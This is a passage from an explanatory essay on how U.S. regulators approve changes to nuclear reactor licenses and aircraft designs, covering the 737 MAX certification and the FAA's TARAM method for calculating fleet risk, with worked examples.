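The ruling would have allowed a single objector to hold up a trivial amendment for months. In January 1983, Congress changed the law to let the NRC put an amendment into effect while a hearing request was pending, if the agency had found that the amendment involved no significant hazards consideration. The NRC then created sections 50.91 and 50.92 and explained them to reactor owners in *New Procedures for Providing Public Notice Concerning Issuance of Amendments* (1983). Section 50.92 also requires the agency to be "particularly sensitive" to requests with irreversible consequences, such as a significant increase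 in the radiation a plant emits. The krypton release is an example, since nobody could have recovered the gas if objectors had later won a hearing.

Under the normal procedure, the public has 30 days to comment on the proposed finding. Until December 2026, people generally had 60 days to request a hearing. The NRC makes a final finding on hazards only if someone requests one. Officials must also try to consult the state, by telephone if necessary, but the state cannot veto the amendment or insist on a delay.

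Section 50.91 provides two faster routes, and the NRC aims to complete either kind of review within a month:

- **Exigent requests** are those that leave no time for a 30-day comment period. The NRC either allows at least two weeks for comments or announces the request through local media near the plant.
- **Emergency requests** are those where delay would force a plant to shut down or cut its power, or would stop it from restarting or returning to its full licensed power. The NRC can issue the amendment without any prior notice, then accept comments and hearing requests afterward.

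In both cases, the owner has to explain why it couldn't have applied sooner. The NRC can insist on the normal notice period if it decides that the owner created the urgency by applying late. Neither route is available for a change that involves significant hazards. The NRC must offer a hearing before it approves such a change, even in an emergency. If the public is in imminent danger, it can issue an order instead.

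### Does the hearing come too late?

A hearing held after an amendment takes effect can still lead the NRC to alter or withdraw it. But by then the owner may have installed new equipment and signed contracts to sell the extra power, so opponents may have to persuade a licensing board to undo changes already made. Section 50.58 of the NRC's rules also bars them from appealing the staff's finding on hazards, which the commissioners can review only on their own initiative.

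The NRC has done this even for large changes. In March 2006, it approved a 20 percent power uprate at Vermont Yankee, at the top of the usual range, while a licensing board was still considering objections to it. The agency found that the uprate involved no significant hazards.

Challenges can continue long after the NRC approves a change, as they have at Palisades, a Michigan plant whose owner is bringing it back from permanent shutdown. The NRC approved the main licensing actions for the restart on July 24, 2025, according to its *News Releases* (2025). Nearly 11 months later, appeals over the restart and over a method of repairing steam generator tubes were still on the commissioners' agenda, according to the Federal Register's *Sunshine Act Meetings* (2026). The licensing boards had ruled in 2025, but the opponents still had no final decision.

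The NRC's defenders reply that most amendments are like Oconee's and few people object to them. The NRC expects only 15 proceedings a year to draw hearing requests, including those over new reactors and license renewals. Gayed reports that the agency expects to grant requests in about 60 percent of them, and that about a third will reach a hearing on the evidence. Requiring a hearing first in every disputed case could delay useful repairs and improvements for the sake of a few serious disputes.

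That is a good argument for letting routine amendments go ahead, but a much weaker one for extended uprates. There are few of them, they change most of the plant's safety analysis, and owners plan them years in advance. The NRC could promise a prior hearing for them without slowing down the hundreds of small amendments. The low number of hearing requests is also weak evidence that the other amendments are harmless, because most neighbors of a plant lack the expertise and money to challenge them.

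### The 2026 rule on contested hearings

The NRC has instead tried to speed up hearings. It proposed a new rule in March 2026 and planned to finish it by October 20, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). The final rule, announced on October 30, took effect on December 3 and applies to proceedings that the NRC announces on or after that date.

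The biggest change is to when a hearing starts. Licensing boards often used to wait for the staff to finish their technical review. Now a hearing must start as soon as practicable after a board accepts a specific objection for argument, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). A board can still wait if the staff cannot yet take a position.

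The rule sorts cases into three tracks. Gayed gives the deadline for requesting a hearing and the target for completing the hearing, both counted from the hearing notice.

| Track | Typical cases | Time to request a hearing | Target for completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | New reactors without an approved design | 60 days | 262 days |
| Focused | Most amendments and license renewals | 45 days | 217 days |
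| Expedited | Measurement and stretch uprates, among others | 30 days | 147 to 162 days |

The original proposal was harder on challengers. It would have given them 30 days in most cases, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuke Drama Shortcut*. It would also have split the early stage into separate decisions on who may take part and which objections a board will hear, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The NRC dropped the split and a proposed requirement that challengers present more of their evidence at the start.

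If met, the new targets would address much of the complaint about late hearings. An extended uprate appears to belong on the focused track, where the hearing should end after about seven months, well before a 12-month technical review does. But the NRC expects most proceedings to take 11 to 13.5 months in total, possibly including appeals, so some disputes would still outlast the review. The agency can also still issue an amendment before the hearing if it finds no significant hazards.

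The faster schedule also makes it harder to challenge an application. Someone who opposes an extended uprate now has 45 days instead of 60 to read the application and prepare specific objections. The hearing may then take place before the NRC staff have published their safety evaluation, so the challenger would have to argue against the owner's calculations without seeing the staff's assessment of them.

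## Approving a change to an aircraft design

Opponents of a reactor amendment can ask for a hearing, but the FAA usually settles a change to an aircraft design with the company that wants it. Much of the negotiation is about which safety standards the new version must meet. A jet can stay in production long enough for the FAA to rewrite many of the standards that applied to the original design, and making every part meet the current ones could mean redesigning much of the airplane.

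### Four routes to approval

The company first classifies the change as minor or major. Under section 21.93 of the aviation rules, a minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. A new reading light would probably be minor. All other changes, such as a new engine, are major, though special rules apply to noise and emissions.

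| Route | When it applies | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Minor change | No appreciable effect on airworthiness | The FAA, or the company under a method the FAA has accepted |
| Amended type certificate | A major change by the company that holds the type certificate | The FAA, relying partly on authorized company staff |
| Supplemental type certificate | A major change by any company; the only option for one that doesn't hold the type certificate | The FAA, or in some cases an organization it has authorized |
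| New type certificate | A change so extensive that nearly the whole design needs checking again | The FAA, relying partly on authorized company staff |

Engineers call a change "substantial" if it needs a new type certificate. Under section 21.19, the FAA looks at how extensively the design, power, thrust or weight would change. If the change is substantial, the entire airplane must meet current standards, according to the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026). Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to avoid substantial changes.

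Whichever route a company takes, its own employees may do much of the checking. Federal law lets the FAA delegate this work to qualified private people, and Boeing has an authorized unit whose members decide on the agency's behalf whether parts of a design comply with regulations. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that this unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. Most countries delegate such work, and the team did not think the amount of delegation was dangerous in itself if the regulator stayed closely involved. But it found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees doing the FAA's work.

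### Which edition of the standards applies

Section 21.101, known as the changed product rule, determines which edition of the standards a changed design must meet. The current text, in eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, works roughly as follows:

1. **Start with today's standards.** The change, and every area it affects, must meet the standards in effect on the day the company applies.
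2. **Decide whether the change is significant.** If it isn't, the company may use older standards. A change is automatically significant if the airplane no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The FAA must also consider earlier design changes, so that a company can't avoid the test by making one large change in small steps.
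3. **Look for exceptions.** Even when a change is significant, older standards can apply to areas it doesn't affect. They can also apply to an affected area if meeting the new standard would add little to safety or would be impractical.
4. **Limit how old the standards can be.** The company generally can't use a standard older than the one in its existing type certificate.
5. **Fill any gaps.** If a new feature is so unusual that current standards don't cover it properly, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

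The rule is less strict for light aircraft. Airliners must also meet the continued-airworthiness requirements in Part 26, even when an exception would otherwise let them use an older standard.

An application to change an airliner design is valid for five years. If the change isn't approved by then, the company must choose a later application date and start from the standards in effect on that date.

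### Turning a passenger jet into a freighter

Suppose a specialist firm applies in 2026 to convert an airliner that the FAA approved under 1985 standards into a freighter. The firm will remove the seats, cut a large cargo door in the fuselage, strengthen the floor and install a barrier to protect the pilots from shifting freight. This is a major change, and the firm doesn't hold the airliner's type certificate, so it needs a supplemental type certificate. The wings, engines and most of the structure stay the same, so the FAA probably wouldn't require a new type certificate.

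The change is probably significant, because the original design relied on people on the main deck to notice a fire, and a freighter has nobody there during flight. The firm therefore starts with the 2026 standards and works through the airplane area by area.

| Area | Effect of the conversion | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| New door, nearby structure and floor | Changed | 2026 |
| Smoke detection and ventilation | Affected, because nobody would see a fire | 2026 |
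| Landing gear | Unaffected if the permitted weights stay the same | 1985 |
| Older fuselage frames near the door | Affected, but the firm says replacing them is impractical | The FAA decides |

Most of the argument is likely to be about the frames. The firm would have to show that the cost of replacing them is out of proportion to the gain in safety. The landing gear would also no longer count as unaffected by the change if the firm raised the maximum landing weight for customers who want to carry more freight, because the gear would have to absorb more force.

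### How the 737 became the MAX

The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in December 1967. The MAX was its twelfth derivative, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a highly critical report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing had been considering a completely new airplane, but in 2011 it decided to put new engines on the 737, under pressure from Airbus, which was selling its competing A320 with more efficient engines.

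The 737 sits low to the ground and the new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wings, and lengthened the nose gear by about 8 inches. These changes made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions, which could make the wings lose lift (a stall).

Boeing first applied for an amended type certificate in January 2012, according to the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020). The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives the application date as June 30, 2012. The FAA granted approval on March 8, 2017, which is within the five-year limit only if the limit is counted from the later date.

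In July 2012, the FAA found that the 737 MAX was a significant change, so current standards applied unless Boeing qualified for an exception. About 40 regulations had exceptions, and the standards applied to the MAX ranged in date from 1967 to 2012. After the MAX crashes, an FAA web page described the changes from the previous model as "minor", which is hard to reconcile with its 2012 finding.

One exception concerned the system that warns pilots about faults. Most new airliners since the early 1980s have had a central display that helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first. Boeing's engineers knew that the 737's older warnings did not meet the latest standard. In a June 2012 presentation, they planned to argue that compliance would be impractical because it would cost too much for the improvement in safety. They also noted that pilots could need more training for a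 new system. The FAA accepted the cost argument.

### MCAS and the safety assessment that fell behind

Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter the MAX's tendency to pitch up. MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer (the small wing at the tail) to push the nose down when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) became too high.

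Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusually tight turns at high speed and limited it to moving the stabilizer 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

The higher limit made the pilot's reaction time much more important. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so under the old limit the stabilizer would stop after just over two seconds. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly to a false activation within four seconds, by which time the stabilizer would have moved about 1.1 degrees. If the pilot took longer, the stabilizer could keep moving until it reached the new limit, more than nine seconds after activation. MCAS could also activate again after the pilot had corrected it.

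The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know in advance which failure to expect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support it and cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and judged the outcome "catastrophic". According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing never gave the FAA this result, because no rule specifically required it to.

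MCAS also relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, so a fault in that sensor could activate it. An earlier version on Boeing's Air Force refueling tanker used at least two sensors. That version moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the control column.

Boeing's safety assessment should have exposed the danger, but parts of it still described the earlier design. Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to cover the low-speed version of MCAS. It also spread the description of the system across several documents.

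Boeing had to show that a "hazardous" MCAS failure had a probability of no more than one in ten million. It multiplied the probability of a failure by one in a thousand because the airplane would rarely be in the relevant flight conditions, so the failure itself could be as likely as one in ten thousand. The review team objected that this allowance came from guidance on choosing flight tests. The rarity of those conditions also seems to offer little protection against a bad sensor, which can falsely indicate an approaching stall during an ordinary climb.

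At the same time, the FAA was delegating more of the work to Boeing. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans. It initially kept responsibility for approving the stabilizer's safety analysis, but gave it to Boeing's authorized staff in December. In January 2017, the FAA rejected a related analysis because some information needed correcting, and let Boeing's staff approve the corrected version.

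Courthouse News reported an inspector general's finding that FAA employees involved in flight tests knew about the MCAS redesign, while certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not. On the morning Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. House investigators could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it.

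Boeing maintains that it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and described it as new. The review team's finding that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of the system partly supports this. But notes from a 2013 Boeing meeting show that employees worried that emphasizing MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training, so they planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing could then disclose MCAS while making it less likely that anyone would examine it closely.

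On October 29, 2018, a false sensor reading activated MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the airplane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA estimated the risk of another crash and issued a directive on pilot procedures, but did not ground the MAX. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in similar circumstances, killing 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later. In its review of Boeing's redesign, the agency treated the reliance on a single sensor, the repeated activations and the amount of stabilizer movement as separate safety issues (FAA, 2022).

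### What the review team found wrong with the rule

The review team concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. Stricter enforcement would therefore not have solved the problem. The team found that the rule worked for individual changes but did not adequately address their combined effects, how systems interact or how pilots respond.

The angle-of-attack sensor shows how this happened. Boeing carried it over from the previous 737, and because none of the changes affected it, the rule did not require a new assessment, even though MCAS now depended on it. The team recommended that companies also examine areas "affecting a change". More broadly, it wanted them to assume that a change affects the whole airplane until they show otherwise.

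The team also criticized the test for requiring a new type certificate. The FAA's guidance focused on large structural changes and did not treat new software or a different role for the pilots as a possible reason to require one. The FAA had no criteria for deciding when an old design could no longer support modern safety features. FAA officials disagreed about how to apply the rule, which does not define important words such as "affect" and "materially".

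The MAX's data sheet, which recorded the approved design, wrongly listed a rule on cockpit equipment and human error as applying to the whole airplane. Boeing had applied the rule only in part, and nobody had assessed MCAS against it. An engineer working on a later derivative could therefore be misled about what the FAA had checked.

The team believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have made MCAS safer. If the agency's specialists had understood the system, they would probably have required a formal paper on its unusual use of the stabilizer. The FAA and Boeing produced 88 such papers on the MAX, but none specifically about MCAS. According to HSToday, the inspector general's later review similarly found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that limitations in the agency's guidance contributed to a serious misunderstanding of the software.

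### The case for and against derivatives

A derivative keeps parts that have flown for many years, so airlines have had time to find faults in them. It costs less to develop than a new design, and pilots can move to it with less training. A very strict rule could also discourage improvements. If a manufacturer had to redesign the cockpit to current standards in order to fit a better engine, it might keep selling the old airplane.

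A new design isn't necessarily safer, either. Regulators grounded Boeing's 787 in January 2013 after two battery fires, although it was a new airplane with its own type certificate. Investigators found flawed safety assumptions and inadequate FAA oversight, much as they later did with the MAX. Experts consistently told a committee set up by the Secretary of Transportation that a new type certificate would not have led to closer scrutiny of the MAX or a safer airplane.

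A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told a Senate committee that this conclusion was "utterly incorrect". He argued that the amended certificate had let Boeing avoid modern safety requirements, including those for crew alerts, and had limited the study of how pilots would use the airplane's systems.

The experts were probably right about MCAS, because even with a new certificate, Boeing's staff could have approved much of the work using the same assumption about pilot reactions. The engineer has a stronger case on crew alerts, because with a new certificate Boeing could not have relied on the changed product rule to keep the old system. Some experts think a modern system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes, but nobody can know whether it would have saved either flight.

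Service history is also weak evidence about the new parts of a derivative. The FAA could learn little from the 737's long record about how the MAX would behave with larger engines and software that no earlier commercial airplane had used. The wish to keep a derivative similar to the original can also create risks. Boeing wanted 737 pilots to need no simulator training for the MAX, which gave it a reason to play down MCAS. Requiring a new certificate for every large change would not remove this commercial pressure. A thorough analysis of how new and old systems work together would address what went wrong more directly.

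### The 2020 Act and the unfinished revision

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can operate an airliner's flight controls without a pilot's command. It also bars the FAA from delegating certain safety findings until the agency has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. From the end of 2022, the FAA could no longer certify an airliner without a modern crew alerting system, but Congress later made a conditional exception for the MAX versions still awaiting approval.

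Revising the changed product rule has taken much longer. Section 117 of the Act required the FAA to form an international team to examine the rule (FAA, *Notice of Availability of Recommendations from the Changed Product Rule (CPR) International*). The team delivered its recommendations in September 2022 (FAA, *Changed Product Rule Recommendations*). The agency later aimed to update the rule by the end of 2025 (Broderick, *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*).

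The FAA was still collecting advice in 2026. In April 2024, it set up the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, a group of aviation specialists, which made 14 recommendations that December. The FAA asked the committee for more detail in July 2025. The committee replied a year later with its *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026), which contains 28 more recommendations.

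Several proposals would address problems that the MAX exposed. Companies would have to keep checking which areas a change affects as the design develops, which might have caught the expansion of MCAS. Data sheets would have a standard format. When deciding whether a design needs a new type certificate, the FAA would compare the finished airplane with a "reference type design" rather than looking only at the size of the latest change. Many small changes could then together require a new certificate, depending on which design the FAA chose as the reference.

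Another recommendation might weaken the rule. The FAA now considers how much the standards have changed when it decides whether a design change is significant. The committee wants to remove that factor. This would make the decision simpler, but a large gap between old and new standards would no longer count as a reason to apply the new ones.

Congress has also told the FAA to invite public comment before it lets a company use older standards for a significant change on the grounds that newer ones are impractical (EPA, 2024). Under this requirement, the FAA would presumably have had to seek comment before accepting Boeing's argument about crew alerts. The provision, section 344, gives the FAA three years to publish a final rule. It is probably part of the FAA reauthorization law of May 2024, which would make the deadline May 2027.

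The existing rule was still in force in August 2026. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* lists no proposal between early July and mid-September to revise it. In June, the agency proposed a separate overhaul of the airliner standards. The Department of Transportation expects the overhaul to make certification faster and cheaper for new and changed airplanes, partly by reducing the need for exemptions and special conditions.

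## Finding unsafe conditions in a fleet and calculating the risk

When the FAA approves an aircraft design, it relies partly on estimates of how often parts will fail and how well pilots will cope. Some of those estimates turn out to be wrong once airlines fly it. The FAA calls the work of finding and correcting the resulting hazards "continued operational safety".

Mechanics, pilots and manufacturers report far more problems than the FAA could correct with binding directives, and most pose little danger. FAA engineers sort the reports with a procedure called Monitor Safety/Analyze Data (MSAD). For airliners and business jets, they then use the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) to estimate how many people a fault would kill if nobody had to fix it. Before the agency issued its first TARAM handbook in November 2011, engineers relied mainly on their own judgment and had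 formal guidance only for engine problems, according to the FAA's *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*.

### From a defect report to a decision

The FAA's *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data* (2023), a since-amended order to agency staff, sets out the procedure in 15 steps. It starts with data, which includes the failure reports that manufacturers must submit, as well as accident records and a database of service difficulties that engineers can search. The FAA's main data-sharing program had 104 sources in 2022, including confidential flight recorder data from airlines and voluntary reports from crews.

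An engineer, or preferably a group of engineers, then triages each report. They ask whether the hazard needs urgent action, whether an existing directive already deals with it, and whether it could involve a cyberattack. If they judge the risk negligible, they file the report so they can look for a trend later.

For an urgent hazard, the FAA can issue an emergency directive first and complete the risk calculation afterward. Otherwise an engineer calculates the risk before anyone chooses a remedy. Some manufacturers do the calculation under an agreement with the FAA, but an FAA engineer must review it.

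The engineer compares the result with a guideline value for that type of aircraft. If the result is above two-thirds of the guideline, the case must go to a Corrective Action Review Board. If the guideline is 3 expected deaths, for example, the board reviews any case above 2. The margin presumably allows for error, since a calculation that gives 2.5 deaths could easily be too low. The board must also review every proposal for a directive, however small the risk. An engineer can close other cases without the board, but should record the reason.

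The board includes at least three engineers besides the one presenting the case, along with specialists in flight testing, maintenance and production. Someone who did not do the calculation must check it before the meeting. The manager of the FAA branch responsible for the aircraft is one of the board's two chairs and decides the case if the members cannot agree.

The board can choose to do nothing about a risk above the guideline, but the branch manager must then sign a memo accepting it. A middle manager can therefore let a fleet keep flying despite such a risk, while only the head of the FAA can ground it.

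Engineers also need to know why the fault occurred. They must do a formal causal analysis if people have died, an earlier remedy has failed, the hazard involves software or several systems, or the cause is unclear. Some causes lie outside the airplane. If a factory hardened a batch of bolts incorrectly, a directive can require airlines to replace the bolts, but the inspectors who oversee the factory have to address the hardening process.

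If the design approval holder can't or won't develop a remedy, or has gone out of business, the FAA must develop one itself. Engineers compare the options by effectiveness, cost, speed and complexity, and may combine two options, such as repeated inspections now and a redesigned part later. The result may be a binding directive or a bulletin that airlines don't have to follow.

After airlines apply the remedy, an engineer checks service data to see whether the remedy worked and whether it introduced a new hazard. Engineers must also share what they learn about flight controls and pilot responses with the staff who certify new designs. This information could correct estimates such as Boeing's four-second assumption about MCAS.

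### How TARAM calculates fleet risk

TARAM's measure of fleet risk is a product of three terms:

**Fleet risk = expected number of failures × conditional probability of an unsafe outcome × severity**

For a part that is equally likely to fail at any age, the expected number of failures is the failure rate per flight hour multiplied by the total hours the affected airplanes have left to fly. The conditional probability is the chance that one failure leads to an accident or another outcome that could kill someone. It may combine the probabilities of several events. For example, an electrical fault might be dangerous only if it starts a fire that the crew fails to put out.

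Severity depends on the injury ratio, which is the average share of people aboard who die in that kind of accident. The FAA calculates it from past accidents, including those in which everyone survived. Multiplying the expected number of accidents by this ratio gives the fleet risk in "weighted events", so an accident that kills half of those aboard counts as half an event. Multiplying that result by the number of people aboard gives the expected number of deaths. Engineers generally use the airplane's full capacity as the number aboard, even if airlines seldom fill it.

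Engineers also calculate individual risk, the chance that a person aboard will die in an hour of flight:

**Individual risk = failure rate × conditional probability × injury ratio**

This protects people who fly on rare airplanes. A fault in a fleet of five airplanes might cause few expected deaths in total because the fleet flies so little, even if each flight is unacceptably dangerous.

Much of the difficulty is in choosing the numbers. An engineer can estimate a failure rate by dividing known failures by hours flown, but a serious fault may not have caused any failures yet. In that case, the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* suggests dividing 0.693 by the hours flown. At the resulting rate, the fleet would have had an even chance of no failures so far. If a fleet has flown 10 million hours without a failure, the estimate is about 7 failures per 100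 million hours.

A design error has no failure rate, because it is present in every airplane all the time. Engineers instead use the rate of an event that makes the error dangerous. For MCAS, that event could be a false reading from the angle-of-attack sensor.

Engineers should then check the calculation against the fleet's accident record. If it implies that the fault should have caused six accidents by now and there have been none, at least one input is probably wrong.

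### The guideline values

The newest version of the handbook is a draft. The FAA had opened it for public comment by March 2025, as the parts makers' association MARPA noted in *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025), and apparently has not issued a final version. It contains these guidelines:

| Measure | Guideline | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet risk over the fleet's remaining life | 3 deaths for airplanes with a capacity of 150 or more; 0.02 weighted events for smaller ones | Above this, the fault may need a mandatory remedy |
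| Individual risk over the fleet's remaining life | 10⁻⁷ per flight hour (one in ten million) | Above this, the fault may need a mandatory remedy |
| Fleet risk while airlines carry out the remedy | 3 deaths or 0.02 weighted events, depending on capacity | The remedy should be quick enough to stay within this |
| The same, when the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic crash on a passenger airline | 1 death or 0.0067 weighted events | The initial response should stay within this |
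| Individual risk while airlines carry out the remedy | 10⁻⁶ per flight hour | Above this, the FAA should consider urgent action |
| The same | 10⁻⁵ per flight hour | Above this, airliners should not carry passengers for any length of time |

The two fleet-risk limits, 0.02 weighted events and 3 deaths, are equivalent at a capacity of 150, because 0.02 multiplied by 150 is 3. For a 300-seat airplane, 3 deaths equal 0.01 weighted events, so the draft is stricter for large airplanes than it would be if the 0.02 limit applied to every fleet. Under the 2011 handbook, engineers measured lifetime fleet risk in weighted events and used expected deaths only for shorter periods.

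The fleet limit matters most for common airplanes. An individual risk of 10⁻⁷ per hour adds up to 0.02 weighted events after 200,000 flight hours. Twenty airplanes that each fly 1,000 hours a year would take ten years to fly that many hours, but a fleet of several hundred airliners would pass it within months. A fault in a common airliner can therefore exceed the fleet limit by a wide margin even when each passenger's risk is very low.

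None of these values triggers action automatically. The board may weigh other factors and its confidence in the calculation, but the FAA expects departures from the guidelines to be rare.

### A worked example

Suppose an airliner part fails once every million flight hours. The fault affects 400 airplanes, each of which will fly 3,000 hours a year for another 20 years. One failure in 100 leads to an accident, and such accidents kill half of the 150 people aboard.

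1. **Exposure:** 400 × 3,000 × 20 = 24 million flight hours.
2. **Expected failures:** 24 million × 10⁻⁶ = 24.
3. **Expected accidents:** 24 × 0.01 = 0.24.
4. **Weighted events:** 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12.
5. **Expected deaths:** 0.12 × 150 = 18.

At a capacity of 150, the draft handbook uses the limit of 3 deaths, and the calculated 18 is six times that. On the older measure, 0.12 weighted events is also six times its limit of 0.02. The individual risk is 10⁻⁶ × 0.01 × 0.5, or 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is a twentieth of its guideline. The board would still have good reason to require a remedy, because the fleet will fly so many hours.

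The next step is to calculate how long the remedy can take. Expected deaths are 18 over 20 years, or 0.9 a year, so the fleet would reach the limit of 3 after about 3.3 years. This period begins when the board decides the fault is unsafe, and it has to be long enough to develop the remedy, issue the directive and let airlines comply.

If airlines do the work at a steady rate, the average airplane flies with the fault for half the compliance period. Suppose the FAA takes one year to issue the directive and gives airlines two years to comply. The average exposure is then two years, and the expected deaths are 1.8, which is within the limit. With a five-year compliance period, the average exposure is 3.5 years and the expected deaths are 3.15, which is over the limit.

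A four-year deadline would keep the risk within the limit, with 2.7 expected deaths, but the FAA tells its engineers not to extend a deadline for that reason alone. If airlines can do the work during normal maintenance within two years, the deadline should be two years. If they can't get enough parts, the FAA could allow more time and require inspections until the parts arrive.

If the fault had already caused a catastrophic crash at a passenger airline, the fleet would reach the limit of 1 death in about 13 months. Even the two-year compliance period would then be too long without interim protection.

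Each accident in this example would kill 75 people, so 3 expected deaths correspond to about a 4 percent chance of one accident. The most likely result is that nobody dies, whichever deadline the FAA chooses, so it is hard to tell from the accident record whether a deadline was sensible.

### Parts that wear out

A metal part with a growing crack becomes more likely to fail as it ages, so a single failure rate would be misleading. Engineers usually model this with a Weibull distribution, a standard way of describing how failures depend on age. The failure rate at age *t* is:

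**h(t) = (β/η) × (t/η)^(β − 1)**

Here η is the age by which about 63 percent of parts will have failed, and β describes how sharply the failure rate rises with age. If β is 1, the rate stays constant. The draft handbook gives β values of 4 for fatigue cracks in aluminum and 2.2 for those in high-strength steel. Doubling a part's age therefore multiplies its failure rate by eight for aluminum and by slightly more than two for high-strength steel.

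In the fleet-risk formula, engineers also replace the failure rate times flight hours with the number of airplanes they expect to develop the crack, multiplied by the chance that nobody finds it in time. Suppose 40 airplanes will develop a crack, mechanics will miss 5 percent of the cracks, and half of the missed ones will cause an accident that kills everyone aboard. The fleet risk is 40 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 1 weighted event. If the part is hard to see and mechanics miss 25 percent, the risk is five times as high.

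According to the FAA, mechanics have historically missed very few structural cracks, and engineers should not assume that mechanics miss every crack just to be cautious. That is reasonable for parts mechanics can see, but much less so for a part deep inside an engine mount.

### The 2022 review and what the FAA changed

Congress ordered an outside review of the method, which the National Academies published as *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). The reviewers accepted the method's basic structure, including the use of causal chains and separate models for random failures and wear. They made 13 recommendations, with timelines of 6 to 18 months, according to FLYING.

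One of the main criticisms of TARAM was that it did not deal properly with uncertainty. The National Academies pointed out that neither the 2011 handbook nor the FAA's order explained how uncertainty in the results should affect a decision. An engineer could give the board an estimate of 18 deaths with little indication of how wrong it might be.

The table in the worked example varies only the chance that a failure leads to an accident. This is often the hardest input to estimate, particularly when it depends on what pilots do.

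| Chance that a failure causes an accident | Expected deaths over 20 years | Time until 3 expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8 | Longer than the fleet's remaining life |
| 1 in 100 | 18 | 3.3 years |
| 1 in 20 | 90 | 8 months |

A board that saw only the middle row would not know how much the required response depends on the estimate. With the lowest estimate, the risk is below two-thirds of the guideline, so the engineer could close the case without the board. With the highest, the board would have only eight months to get the fault corrected.

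The reviewers also found that the FAA relied heavily on expert opinion to estimate probabilities and consequences. Its main data-sharing program had no worldwide operational data, and engineers sometimes waited months for the data they requested. Some FAA offices used the TARAM worksheets, while others used a variant with its own spreadsheets. The advice was vague about when engineers should calculate individual risk for the most dangerous flights instead of the average flight.

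The FAA has addressed several of these points. The draft handbook lets engineers calculate individual risk for unusually dangerous flights only if at least ten such flights are likely. It also calls for engineers to record how confident they are in each input, and explains how to do a sensitivity study, which repeats a calculation with high and low estimates. The amended FAA order recommends such a study when uncertainty is high, especially for severe hazards and those whose risk is above two-thirds of the guideline.

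But the sensitivity study is optional, because the order uses "should" for it and only "must" creates a requirement. An engineer can still give the board a single number for a hazard that is both uncertain and severe.

The FAA also tells engineers to use their best estimates and not to exaggerate a risk to be safe. It argues that inflated figures would draw limited staff and money away from worse hazards. This is a good reason not to build caution into every input, because multiplying several cautious guesses can produce an absurd result. But a best estimate is least reliable when engineers have little data, which is when caution is most useful. Giving the board both the best estimate and a plausible bad case would avoid most of this conflict, so requiring a study of both for severe hazards seems worth the extra work.

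The FAA counts deaths on the ground when it calculates an injury ratio, but divides only by the number of people aboard. The National Academies noted that the ratio can therefore exceed 1, even though the FAA defines it as a probability. This matters most for freighters, which carry few people but can kill many on the ground.

### The 2018 estimate for the 737 MAX

In December 2018, weeks after the Lion Air crash, the FAA used TARAM to estimate the danger from MCAS on the 737 MAX. According to the House committee that investigated the airplane, the estimate was about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the software. If each accident killed everyone aboard, the total would be 750 times the guideline of 0.02 weighted events.

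The FAA nevertheless let the MAX keep flying under its directive on pilot procedures while Boeing worked on a change to the software. The method allows this in principle, because even when the lifetime risk is high, the risk over the next few months may be low enough to leave time for a remedy.

The MAX probably did not have that much time. If, for illustration, the 15 accidents came at a steady rate over 30 years and killed 150 people each, there would be 75 expected deaths a year, and the fleet would reach the limit of 3 in about two weeks. Boeing had delivered only a small part of the eventual fleet by then, so the real risk in the first year was much lower. But even at a tenth of 75 deaths a year, the fleet would reach the draft handbook's limit of 1 expected death in about seven weeks and the limit of 3 in about five months. The Ethiopian Airlines crash came less than five months after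 the Lion Air crash.

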